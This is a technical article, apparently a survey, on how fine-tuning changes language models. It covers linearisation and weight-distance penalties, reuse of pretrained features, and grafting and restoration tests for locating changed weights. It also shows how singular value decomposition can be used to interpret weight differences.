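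The reuse is easiest to see in a single weight matrix. Let h be the activation vector entering the matrix at one token position, and let g measure how sensitive the model's output is to each of the matrix's outputs. The gradient for this matrix is ghᵀ, so its update is a sum of a_i g_i h_iᵀ over the training examples (and positions, if there are several). The update responds only to activation patterns that the original model already produced on those examples, or to combinations of them. It changes the matrix's output only in directions to which the original model's output was already sensitive. It can strengthen, weaken and recombine existing features, but it can't build a new one over several layers, because that requires changes that depend on each other.

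### How nearly linear fine-tuning is in practice

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a pull towards θ0 in order to bring this regime about. They first bound how far the weights can move by training time t:

‖θ_t − θ0‖ ≤ 2Le(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where e is the size of the original model's errors on the training data and L is the most that the outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights. With a penalty, the distance never exceeds 2Le/λ. Without one, the bound keeps growing with t. They then bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearised counterpart:

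gap ≤ 2L²e(4L′e/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

L′ limits how fast the gradient itself changes as the weights move, and is zero for an exactly linear model.

This second bound grows roughly in proportion to training time, so it gives no assurance about a long training run. It also does not fall to zero as λ increases, because in the proof the linearised model trains without the penalty. The gap between the two models therefore includes the effects of both the penalty and curvature, and for an exactly linear model the bound rises with λ.

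The experiments also differ from the theory, which assumes squared error and plain gradient descent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and AdamW. Like Tian and colleagues, they applied the pull towards the original weights only when a step that lowers the task loss would move the weights back towards the start. At the minimum of the penalised objective, a step that lowers the task loss points away from the start and exactly balances the pull, so the selective rule would switch the pull off there. These runs therefore don't test the closed-form solution directly.

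Their main model was RoBERTa base (125 million parameters), with LoRA at rank 8. They tried eight penalty strengths on two tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (the CoLA dataset) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The SST-2 results follow, with distance measured on the trainable parameters.

| λ | Distance from start | Gap from linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
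| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the model closer to its linearised version, with little loss of accuracy up to λ = 10. That holds among the penalised runs on SST-2, but every penalty from 0.1 to 2 left the model further from linear than no penalty did. On CoLA, a penalty of 50 reduced the distance from the original weights by a factor of 3.4, but the gap between the model and its linearised version fell only from 1.47 to 1.06, and accuracy fell by five percentage points. If curvature alone caused the gap, it should have shrunk with the square of the distance, by a factor of about 12. Much of the measured gap probably has some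 other source, such as differences in how the two models were trained.

The paper also tests whether the kernel can predict performance before training. K breaks down into independent patterns across the training examples, each with an eigenvalue s. Penalised training leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the required change along each pattern undone. In the two-question example, the eigenvalue is 1.9 for changing both in the same way and 0.1 for changing them in opposite ways, so training leaves 5% of the first change and 50% of the second undone. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues summarise the eigenvalues by their condition number, which is the largest divided by the smallest after adding a small constant to each. They estimate it from 32 examples.

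Datasets with lower condition numbers generally had higher accuracy. When the key matrices of three layers were trained, the condition number was 2,320 for CoLA, 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp reviews and 9.6 for IMDb film reviews, and accuracy rose in that order from 73.3% to 89.5%. The ranking was also exact for two of the three other choices of matrices. The exception was layers 0 and 11, where the paper calls the correlation perfect, but its own figures show IMDb with both a higher condition number and a higher accuracy than Yelp. Among small models that generate text, the ranking was exact for GPT-2 on three datasets and had one pair out of order for OPT-125M on four.

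The condition number was almost useless for choosing which layers to train on a given dataset. On IMDb it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attribute such mismatches to keeping the added constant fixed while the number and type of trainable parameters changed. The condition number is also limited because it depends only on the inputs, while the closed-form solution also contains r. A task is easy when the change it requires lies along patterns with large eigenvalues.

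They emphasise that their analysis covers only penalised runs, but ordinary fine-tuning is sometimes close to linear as well. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) compared linearised and ordinary fine-tuning in a 16-shot setting, where there are very few training examples. On SST-2, the linearised model reached 87.5% and the fine-tuned model 88.3%, against 79.0% with no training. These experiments used a prompt that reduced the task to filling in a missing word. When the prompt was just the review followed by the blank, the linear approximation did poorly. This fits the idea that linearisation works when the original model can already nearly do the task. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a linearisation result for fully connected networks, but only above some unspecified width.

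In other cases ordinary fine-tuning is clearly not linear. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned CLIP image models on eight classification tasks without a distance penalty. When they put each finished update Δ into the linear formula f(x; θ0) + J(x)Δ, the accuracy was significantly lower than the fine-tuned model's for every model size. When they trained the linearised model from the start, it came close to ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks. So an update that worked in the linear formula usually existed, but ordinary training had found a different one.

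### The preference for pretrained features

A linearised model can't learn new features, so the theory above doesn't settle whether a network that can learn them would still mostly reuse the old ones. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, study two kinds of small network that can learn new features.

The simpler kind, a diagonal linear network, multiplies each input by two weights in turn and adds up the results. Each input acts as a feature, and its coefficient is the product of its two weights. Lippl and Lindsey pretrain this network from tiny weights, reset the second layer and fine-tune until the error is zero, with no explicit penalty. Many sets of coefficients may fit the new data. Gradient descent ends at the set with the lowest total cost, where a feature with pretrained coefficient p and new coefficient β costs (if the second layer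 is reset to zero)

p · q(2β/p), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

The implicit penalty for giving a feature a new coefficient of absolute value 1 is about 8.6 if the absolute value of its pretrained coefficient was 0.01, 0.93 if it was 1, and 0.01 if it was 100. Fine-tuning this network therefore favours pretrained features even without an explicit distance penalty.

The form of the penalty on a feature also depends on how strong the feature was in pretraining. If the feature was nearly absent, the penalty is roughly proportional to β, like an L1 penalty, which favours adding few new features. If it was much stronger than the new task needs, the penalty is about β²/p, like an L2 penalty, which favours using many such features a little. In between, the network prefers pretrained features but tends to use only a few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection,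 and they prove an exact trade-off in which the more the penalty favours sparsity, the less it depends on pretraining.

One analysis of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units uses an explicit L2 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, mainly because this is easier to treat mathematically than gradient descent alone. The resulting penalty on each unit depends on its strength after pretraining and on how far its direction turns during fine-tuning. Even a small turn usually makes this penalty more like L1, so nested selection should arise more easily in these networks.

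Lippl and Lindsey tested the theory on synthetic tasks where they knew which features were needed. In one test, pretraining used 40 of 1,000 inputs and the new task used some of those 40. The diagonal network gained little when the new task needed fewer features, until they shrank its weights after pretraining, which moved it into the intermediate range. The ReLU network benefited without rescaling, though they acknowledge that they had seen this result before deriving the theory for it. In another test, only 20 or 30 of the 40 features carried over. Fine-tuning then did better than both training from scratch and training only the last layer, so the networks were using old features and learning new ones.

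The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Lippl and Lindsey trained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 image categories in CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy and left the network's activations varying along fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. A vision transformer's activations showed the same pattern without rescaling, and rescaling its weights made it less accurate.

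Weight scale therefore affects how selective the reuse is, as well as where a distance penalty puts the change. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of diagonal networks and finds that the relative size of the two layers before pretraining also matters. A smaller first layer lets the network both reuse its features and refine them. If an experimenter finds that fine-tuning relied on a handful of pretrained features, that may reflect the task, but it may also result from how the model was initialised.

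A network can also learn new features while keeping its old ones. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a task that needs one feature the pretrained network lacks. If the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones, fine-tuning learns the missing feature and preserves the others. The number of examples required grows only linearly with the input dimension. Their result is about training speeds and involves no distance penalty.

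### Wrappers around existing capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked for reuse inside small transformers whose abilities they controlled. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model on strings of letters to do several tasks, including counting a given letter. In most of the counting examples the model had to count a's, and in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of them it had to count b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

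Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper: a small, localised transformation of an ability the model already has. They found evidence of a wrapper in the models that had rarely counted b's before being fine-tuned on data with the shortcut. At the smaller of the two learning rates, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and performance on b's fell accordingly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could also still predict the number of a's.

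They then retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's again. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A baseline pretrained to count b's took 4,500. The difference is therefore much smaller in the case where the wrapper was found, so the pruning result is the stronger evidence there.

In a further test, Jain and colleagues took language models trained on simple children's stories and fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing plot twists. Two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of stories, the same proportion as a control model trained only on stories without twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, the proportions were 56% and 44% for the two models and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. The ability to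 write twists had evidently survived fine-tuning in some form, although these results don't show that a few neurons had been suppressing it.

The experiments used learning rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining rate, with no weight-distance penalty, and the results depended on the learning rate. In a second set of models, whose counting ability was written directly into the weights, attention stayed on the letter a at the smaller rate, even after training to count b's. The larger rate moved attention away from a when the data contained no shortcut. A small learning rate keeps a model near θ0 much as a penalty does, so it may be partly responsible for the wrappers. The shortcut also matters, because it made a minimal change enough to succeed on the training data.

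### Telling the task's reuse from the penalty's

In the linearised regime, the update is always a combination of the original model's gradients, even if the training labels are random. So the fact that a strongly penalised model reuses existing features is not evidence that the task requires reuse.

Suppose the task requires the output to change by 3. An existing feature contributes δ when its weight moves by δ. A new feature contributes ab, where weight a detects the pattern, weight b passes it on, and both start at 0.01. The L2 penalty is (λ/2)δ² for the existing feature and, as with the LoRA factors, about λ|ab| for the new one. For a contribution of 0.1, the penalty is 0.005λ with the existing feature and about 0.1λ with the new one, so a small change comes almost entirely from the existing feature. The new feature becomes worthwhile only once the existing weight has moved by about 1.

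With squared error and λ = 5, the existing feature contributes 0.5 of the required change of 3, and the new one contributes practically nothing. With λ = 1 they contribute about 1 each, and with λ = 0.1 the existing feature contributes about 1 and the new one about 1.9. Without a penalty, gradient descent gets nearly the whole change from the existing feature, because the gradients of a and b are tiny at first and the error is gone before they have grown. An experimenter who ran only λ = 5 would see pure reuse, but the model would have learned only a sixth of what the task required. An experimenter who ran only λ = 0.1 would conclude that the task depends mostly on a new feature, although ordinary training hardly uses it.

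Varying λ helps to separate these cases. At each strength, the experimenter can measure performance on held-out examples and test for reuse, for instance by checking whether the linear formula still reproduces the fine-tuned model's answers. If performance stays at the unpenalised level under a penalty strong enough to make the model nearly linear, the existing features are sufficient for the task. If performance recovers only as λ falls and new components begin to change, those features are probably insufficient. Repeating the run with the strongest penalty on shuffled labels is a useful control. If the measure of reuse comes out the same, it reflects the penalty rather than the task.

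None of this shows what ordinary fine-tuning does, so the unpenalised run needs the same tests. In the CLIP experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, for example, linear training was usually sufficient, but the update from ordinary fine-tuning did not work in the linear formula. Failing the linear test doesn't prove that the model has learned new features, since large changes to several existing features also interact. A test like Jain and colleagues', which removes a few neurons to see whether the old behaviour returns, is more specific. The learning rate and the length of training should also vary in the unpenalised run, because both limit how far the weights can move even when λ is zero.

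## Locating the change and testing that it causes the behaviour

If a weight-distance penalty works as intended, the weights that still move are the ones the task needs. The simplest way to check this is to train a network in which the experimenter already knows where the change has to be.

### A toy network with a known answer

In January 2026, Liu set up such a case with two networks that have the same three-layer architecture. The teacher has random weights, and its outputs serve as the training data. The student, which stands in for a pretrained model, starts with copies of the teacher's first and third layers but a different random second layer, and it trains to match the teacher's outputs. Changing only the second layer is enough, because giving it the teacher's weights would make the two networks identical. In Liu's similar picture of language models, early layers turn words into an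 internal representation, late layers turn it back into words, and a new task in the same language may require changes only to the layers in between.

Only the second layer needed to change, but without a penalty its weights moved less than those of the other two layers, so ranking the layers by movement would have been misleading. When Liu added an L1 penalty on distance from the student's initial weights, with λ = 0.001, only the second layer kept a clearly non-zero update. The other layers moved substantially at first, then returned almost to their starting values, so stopping the run early would have given the wrong answer. Liu suspects that Adam caused this early movement.

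The update under the penalty shows which layer had to change but is a poor guide to the teacher's weights, because the student's second layer ended up far from the teacher's. Liu suggests that the inputs to this layer are sparse, so that many different matrices work equally well. For example, if a unit in the first layer is never active, the second-layer weights that read from it don't affect the output. The L1 penalty then keeps those weights at the student's random starting values, whatever the teacher's values are.

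The experiment shows that ranking by movement can fail and that an L1 penalty can succeed where it fails, but it gives little evidence of how often either happens in language models. The student's second layer was random, so it had learned nothing that training could reuse or preserve, whereas a pretrained model can often nearly do the new task already. The experiment was also designed so that only one layer needed to change, and a real task may have no such layer. Liu reports only one penalty strength and no repeats with other random seeds.

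### Learning which weights may move

Earlier methods for language models also learned which weights to change together with their new values, but to save storage rather than to interpret the model. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) write the update as z ⊙ w, where w holds trainable numbers and z is a mask that selects which of them are applied. They include an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each weight that changes, regardless of the size of the change.

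The number of moved weights changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Guo and colleagues therefore make each mask entry a random number between 0 and 1 during training, with a distribution that training can shift towards either end. The entry can be exactly 0, which leaves the weight at its pretrained value. The penalty is based on the expected number of entries above 0, which changes smoothly. With their settings, each weight starts with a 99.3% chance of being free to move, and each free weight adds 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ to the loss. In a model with 340 million weights, such as BERT-large, the penalty would be about 42 if all the weights were free and about 0.2 if 0.5% were.

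After this training, they keep the largest 0.5% of the entries in the update, reset the other weights and train the kept entries a little longer. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-large averaged 80.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Diff pruning averaged 79.4, and a version that can also switch off whole matrices averaged 80.6. They also fine-tuned the model normally, kept the 0.5% of weights that had moved furthest and trained those longer, but this averaged only 75.5. Both procedures select by size at the end, so the difference comes from penalising the number of moved weights during training, which evidently makes the size of a weight's movement a better guide to its importance.

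Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, choose which weights to train before training starts. They estimate each weight's Fisher information, the sensitivity measure used in elastic weight consolidation, and train only the least sensitive weights. Their aim is to combine updates for different tasks without interference, and they report better results than earlier methods. To check whether the least sensitive weights are the same for every task, they used data from one task to select the least sensitive 10% of the weights, set those to zero and measured accuracy on the other tasks. For T5-Large, a language model, accuracy stayed within 2% of its original value on all seven tasks, whichever task was used for the selection. For a small image model, it ranged from 85% to 118% of the original.

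The method chooses which weights to update using a rule that picks nearly the same ones for any task, so it offers little help in finding where a task requires change. "Localized" in the title refers to the update's effects, which should appear only on the task's own inputs.

A model that learns well when only certain weights can change might have learned just as well if different weights had been trained. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) tested this with LoRA in *Not How Many, But Which*. They froze one of LoRA's two thin matrices at random values and trained only a small number of entries in the other, which starts at zero. They chose these entries either at random or by the size of their gradients on a few examples before training. In supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, training 50,000 random entries raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.0% to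 61.6%. Training entries chosen by gradient size raised it to about 62%, and full LoRA raised it to 62.4%.

Sehanobish and Lovering conclude that the choice of weights matters little in supervised fine-tuning. Their results for the other four models support this less clearly. Full LoRA improved those models by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Random entries achieved between about a fifth and two fifths of that gain, while the better of the two gradient-based choices always achieved more than half. The absolute differences are all below one percentage point, so they may not mean much. But the result for the smallest model shows that successful training with a restricted set of weights doesn't prove that the set is special, so any such experiment needs a comparison with random sets.

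### Copying the located weights into the original model

A more direct test uses the finished update and involves no further training. Let m be a mask with a 1 for every weight the experimenter has located and a 0 for every other. The experimenter builds the model

θ0 + m ⊙ Δ

and checks whether it shows the new behaviour. If it does, the changes to those weights are sufficient. After a run with an L1 penalty, copying every weight that moved would simply recreate the penalised model. The test is informative when the experimenter copies only part of the update, such as the middle layers of the university model, to see whether it then gives bare city names.

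Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call this grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, without a penalty, on 13 classification tasks, then searched for a small set of weights to copy for each task. They started with the weights that had moved most, then added and removed weights over 100 gradient steps on the task loss. In their main experiments, copying fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Accuracy on film-review sentiment was 92.3% for the full fine-tuned model and 92.4% for the graft. On a harder task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 88.0% for the full model and 84.7% for the graft.

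The search uses the task's training data, so it might learn the task by picking useful entries out of a very large number, whether or not the fine-tuned model relies on them. Panigrahi and colleagues also compared the answers of the graft and the full model example by example. On the sentiment task, the two gave the same label 95.3% of the time, whereas two classifiers with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree about 86% of the time. On the harder task, the figures are 88.9% and about 76%. The graft therefore reproduces many of the full model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which suggests that it captures part of what the full model does. Running the same search on a model fine-tuned with shuffled labels would be a more direct check.

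*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the sufficiency test to single attention heads and neurons. This is meant to avoid a mistake that is easy to make with activation patching, the standard method of copying a component's activations from one model or input to another. A late attention head may seem essential because it passes on a signal from earlier layers, even if fine-tuning never changed its weights. Copying that head's activations would restore the behaviour, but copying its weights would have no effect.

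Their measure of success is internal. They average the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, which gives a direction associated with following instructions. A component's score is

(s_patched − s_original) / (s_fine-tuned − s_original)

where s is the similarity between a model's activations and that direction. A score of 0.3 would mean that one component's new weights closed 30% of the gap between the two models. By this measure, the likely sources of the change were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collected the signal and passed it on. However, a component can restore the internal direction without restoring the behaviour, so an experimenter should also check the text the model produces.

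Testing every neuron this way takes too much compute, so Sun and colleagues first estimate each score by multiplying the change in each weight by the gradient of s with respect to that weight and summing the products. This is the same linear approximation used in the linearised regime, so it should be more accurate for a small, penalised update than for a large one, although their experiments used ordinary fine-tuned models.

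### Restoring the original weights in the fine-tuned model

A set of weights can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Suppose the university model gives bare city names whenever an internal score rises by at least 1, and fine-tuning changed layers 5 and 20 so that each raises the score by 1. Copying either changed layer into the original model produces the behaviour, but restoring either layer's original weights in the fine-tuned model does not remove it. If each change raises the score by 0.6 instead, neither is sufficient but both are necessary, because restoring either layer removes the behaviour.

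The necessity test builds the model

θ − m ⊙ Δ = θ0 + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ

The equation means that restoring the located weights in the fine-tuned model gives the same model as copying all the other changes into the original one. Ye and colleagues ran this test by restoring the weights that had changed most, and found that accuracy improved.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) used both tests to find where models retrieve newly learned facts. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then gave each model a sentence that named one actor and had it fill in the co-star. Their method can process some words with the fine-tuned weights and the rest with the original weights. It leaves the earlier computation in place, whereas activation patching overwrites any information that has reached the patched point.

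Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last word before the answer nearly recovered the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. The fine-tuned weights could attach the new fact to the actor's name as the model read the name, or retrieve the fact at the last word before the answer when the original weights had processed the name.

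Nief and colleagues then narrowed down the second route using a control model fine-tuned on sentences of the same form but without the tested facts. They copied weights into this model from one that had learned the facts. For Gemma and Llama, most of the performance returned when they copied only the attention output matrices and feedforward networks in the last quarter of the layers, and only for the last word. Comparing against the control separates weights that hold the facts from weights that learned the sentence format.

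They acknowledge several limits. There are far too many combinations of places and components to test them all, and changes in different components may cancel out in unexpected ways. In further tests with 20 Wikipedia articles about real films, each route was weaker by itself. They also usually count an answer as correct if it is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

In any necessity test, a behaviour may also disappear after restoration because the mixed model has stopped working properly. Nief and colleagues found that mixing weights from two models sometimes produced a model that put most of its probability on common words such as "the". After restoration, the university model should answer in full sentences again, as the original model did, and its performance on unrelated prompts should not get worse. If it produces nonsense instead, the test hasn't shown that the restored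 weights carried the behaviour.

### Comparing with random sets

The usual control repeats both tests with random sets of the same number of weights. This isn't always a fair comparison, because a few weights may account for most of the movement, as they did in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, and a located set might then have a larger effect only because it contains more of the update. A second control should match the norm (the overall size of the change) as well as the number of weights. The experimenter can draw random weights that moved by similar amounts, preferably from the same types of matrix, or scale up the changes in a random set.

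Panigrahi and colleagues compared the grafts they found by searching with random sets of weights and with the weights that had moved most. When the sets were small, the grafts did much better than either. The change in the most-moved weights has the largest norm of any set of that size, so norm can't explain the grafts' advantage.

Random sets sometimes pass the sufficiency test too, as the scaled-up random entries did in *Language Models are Super Mario*. If an experimenter used an elaborate method to select 10% of such a model's weights, copied them and saw the behaviour appear, the result would be little evidence of where the change is located.

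Sehanobish and Lovering's reinforcement learning experiments show the clearest difference between training chosen weights and training weights picked at random. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and rewards the better ones. Training 10,000 weights picked at random left a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 9.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 9.5% before training. Training 10,000 weights with large gradients raised it to about 64%, slightly above full LoRA. They attribute this to gradients that point in nearly unrelated directions from one step to the next, so that most weights end up almost where they started. The difference was much smaller for a Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned. Its score on harder problems rose from 43.6% to 50.2% with random weights and to about 51% with chosen ones.

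They also compared the size of the weight change with the change in the models' predictions. In the Qwen models, the chosen sets considerably altered the 25 most likely tokens at each position, while random sets whose weights had changed by similar amounts barely altered them. This is close to the norm control, but each set had its own training run, so the comparison doesn't test different parts of one update.

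A necessity test removed entries from a fully trained LoRA update in order of gradient score. Accuracy fell faster than with random removal in all four combinations of model and dataset. On the hardest dataset for the larger model, where LoRA had added 21.6 percentage points, the accuracy gap between the two removal orders reached 12.2 points. The scores came from the original model before training, so in this setting they predicted which parts of a separate, unrestricted run would matter.

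### Several sets of weights may each be enough

A set of weights that passes all these tests may not be the only one that does. Sehanobish and Lovering got good results by training weights with high Fisher information, and Iurada and colleagues got good results by training those with low Fisher information. They used different models, tasks and ways of estimating Fisher information, but their results together make it hard to argue that Fisher information identifies the one place where learning has to happen.

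In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) fine-tune a model briefly on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and use the direction of that small step to estimate which neurons will matter later. Because training could end at many equally valid solutions, they sample ten distances along the direction and average the results. They object to locating a task's weights in the original model because a model that can't yet do the task has no mechanism for doing it, and the weights that seem relevant may differ greatly from those that matter after training.

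The experimenter can test whether other weights could produce the same behaviour by freezing the located weights and training again. In the earlier example of two interchangeable weights, an L1 penalty moves only the slightly more effective one. If the experimenter freezes that weight, the other moves about as far instead, and the penalised loss is almost the same. The first run therefore located a sufficient change, but changing the other weight would have worked almost as well. If retraining instead needs a much larger total movement, or can't learn the task, the original location matters more.

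Repeating the run with other random seeds is a weaker check, since every run may favour the same option because it has a slightly smaller penalty, but it does show how finely the experimenter can describe the location. Sehanobish and Lovering found that their choice of individual entries depended on the random values in LoRA's frozen matrix, while the layers and types of matrix stayed the same. This makes sense because each trainable entry links one output to one random direction in the input, and a new seed changes the directions. When the frozen matrix was held constant, two separate samples of training data gave sets that overlapped by 95%. Two random sets of 10,000 entries from the roughly 20 million available would share about five entries. For a penalised run, the experimenter should compare the overlap in weights, heads and layers with what chance would give, and report only the levels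 that repeat.

Varying λ shows which changes persist under a stronger penalty. In the earlier two-weight example with slopes of 1 and 0.03, the L1 penalty moves the first weight at any λ below 1 and the second only below 0.03, so lowering λ adds the second weight to the list of changes and keeps the first. If a slight change in λ replaces one layer on the list with another, the two are probably interchangeable. The experimenter also has to measure performance at each λ, because a short list is worthless if the model hasn't learned the task.

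### Whether the penalised model represents the ordinary one

Panigrahi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question, in a short experiment on two tasks. Their main results came from models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they switched to AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, they could no longer find a small graft that performed well. Adding an L1 penalty on movement, with strength 0.001, made such grafts possible again. (Liu used the same value, but the two strengths aren't comparable because the networks and losses differ.)

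This supports the idea that a distance penalty can concentrate a language model's change in a small set of weights. But an experimenter who examined only the penalised model would conclude that the skill was in a few thousand weights, which was apparently false of the ordinary AdamW model. However, small grafts also existed without a penalty after plain gradient descent and after AdamW training on eight tasks at once. Panigrahi and colleagues left a fuller study of the penalty to future work.

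They found a similar discrepancy with biases, the constants that a network adds after multiplying by its weights. Training only RoBERTa's biases worked about as well as training all its parameters, yet copying the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model into the original didn't reproduce the skill. Changing the biases was therefore enough to learn the task, but ordinary fine-tuning had learned it some other way.

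Finding that fine-tuning changed the same weights in two models doesn't establish that they learned the same thing, because the same weights can hold different solutions. Panigrahi and colleagues took the small sets of weights they had located for the question-answering task, reset them to their pretrained values and trained only those weights. Accuracy on the task rose from 84.7% to 87.4%, but accuracy on a related task that the model hadn't trained on, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, fell from 80.1% to 66.4%.

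To find out whether a penalised run shows what ordinary fine-tuning changes, the experimenter can apply both causal tests to the ordinary update, using only the weights that the penalised run moved. The first test copies the ordinary model's values for those weights into the original model, and the second restores their original values in the ordinary model. In the example with two interchangeable weights, ordinary training moves each by 0.5, while the penalised run moves only the first. Copying the first weight from the ordinary run supplies half of the required change, and restoring it removes half, so the penalised run has identified only half of what produces the behaviour in the ordinary model. These tests also need random sets of weights matched for size and norm as a comparison, because a large enough piece of an ordinary update may produce the behaviour whichever weights it includes.

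### Standards for explaining a change in behaviour

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten requirements for an explanation of how a model's behaviour has changed between two versions. Several match the checks above. The explanation should name specific components, hold across seeds and rephrased prompts, pass a causal test, and separate correlations from the results of interventions. Another requirement is specificity, meaning that the explanation should apply to the particular fine-tune being studied and not to fine-tuning in general.

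They test specificity with a placebo. They fine-tuned small language models on bad medical advice and measured how often the models told users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help. The smallest model did so for 29% of prompts before fine-tuning, and the bad advice lowered that rate by between 8.6 and 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The placebo model was trained with the same LoRA settings but on correct medical advice, and its rate didn't change significantly.

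The activations of the original and harmful models differed most in the third-to-last layer. Replacing the harmful model's activations in that layer with the original model's raised the rate by 11.8 percentage points. The same replacement in an early layer had no significant effect, and neither did replacing the placebo model's activations in the third-to-last layer. Putting the harmful model's activations into the original model lowered its rate by 18.3 points. The results were stable across three seeds.

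These controls are more thorough than those in most work on locating updates, but they don't establish where the changed weights are. The activations in a late layer depend on every earlier layer, so replacing them also undoes the effects of any changes in those earlier layers. Nief and colleagues make the same criticism of activation patching in general. Copying and restoring the late layer's weights would show whether its own changes matter.

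The placebo is also easy to use with a penalised run. For the university model, the experimenter could train a second copy on the same questions with the same λ, but with correct answers in full sentences. Layers that change in both runs may only be adapting to the subject or style of the dataset, so those that change only when the answers are bare city names are better candidates for the causal tests.

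## Reading what the update does inside the model

Suppose the causal tests show that the university model answers with only a city's name because of a change to one matrix in layer 14. The change might respond to questions about places or to any question at all. It might make the city's name more likely, or it might make the reply end early. Any of these could produce the same test results on university questions, but they would have very different effects on a request for a history essay. To tell them apart, the experimenter must find out which inputs the change responds to and what it adds to the model's computation.

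### The directions in a weight difference

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change in a matrix into rank-one pieces:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The vectors v_i are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the matrix's input, the vectors u_i are the same in its output, and σ_i is the size of piece i. When an activation vector a enters the matrix, the update adds

ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

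to the output. So v_i shows what the piece responds to, and u_i shows what it writes. If σ_1 is 0.5 and the activation has a component of 2 along v_1, the first piece adds one unit of u_1. If the activation is perpendicular to v_1, the piece adds nothing.

A rank-one update is the easiest low-rank update to interpret because it has only one input direction, v, and one output direction, u. The experimenter can look for texts whose activations align with v and check which tokens u makes more likely. A single added vector, like the steering vectors researchers have trained on bad medical advice, is simpler still because the model adds it whatever the input, which leaves only an output direction to interpret.

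When an update has several pieces, the SVD may not separate them meaningfully. Suppose the university model also learns to give a bare surname when asked who wrote a book. The change is u_a v_aᵀ + u_b v_bᵀ, where v_a and v_b are the activation patterns for the two kinds of question, u_a favours cities and u_b favours surnames. Let u_a and u_b be perpendicular, and let v_a and v_b have a cosine of 0.6, since both patterns come from questions. The SVD has to return perpendicular input directions, so it can't return v_a and v_b. Its first piece, of size 1.26, responds to the average of the two patterns and favours cities and surnames equally. Its second, of size 0.63, responds to the difference between the patterns and favours cities over surnames. The pieces add up to the right matrix, but each mixes the two habits the model learned.

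Even so, the directions often have a recognisable meaning. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) compared the attention matrices of CLIP image models before and after fine-tuning. The matrices' singular directions barely moved, but most singular directions of the difference between the matrices matched the new subject, based on a language model's ratings of their descriptions. After fine-tuning on a dataset of flowers, the top directions corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". *Beyond Components* (2025) decomposed whole weight matrices in GPT-2 Small and trained a mask to choose which directions to keep. On one task, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an exact-match score of 0.77. A small share of the directions can therefore produce much of a behaviour, although these need not be the ones with the largest singular values.

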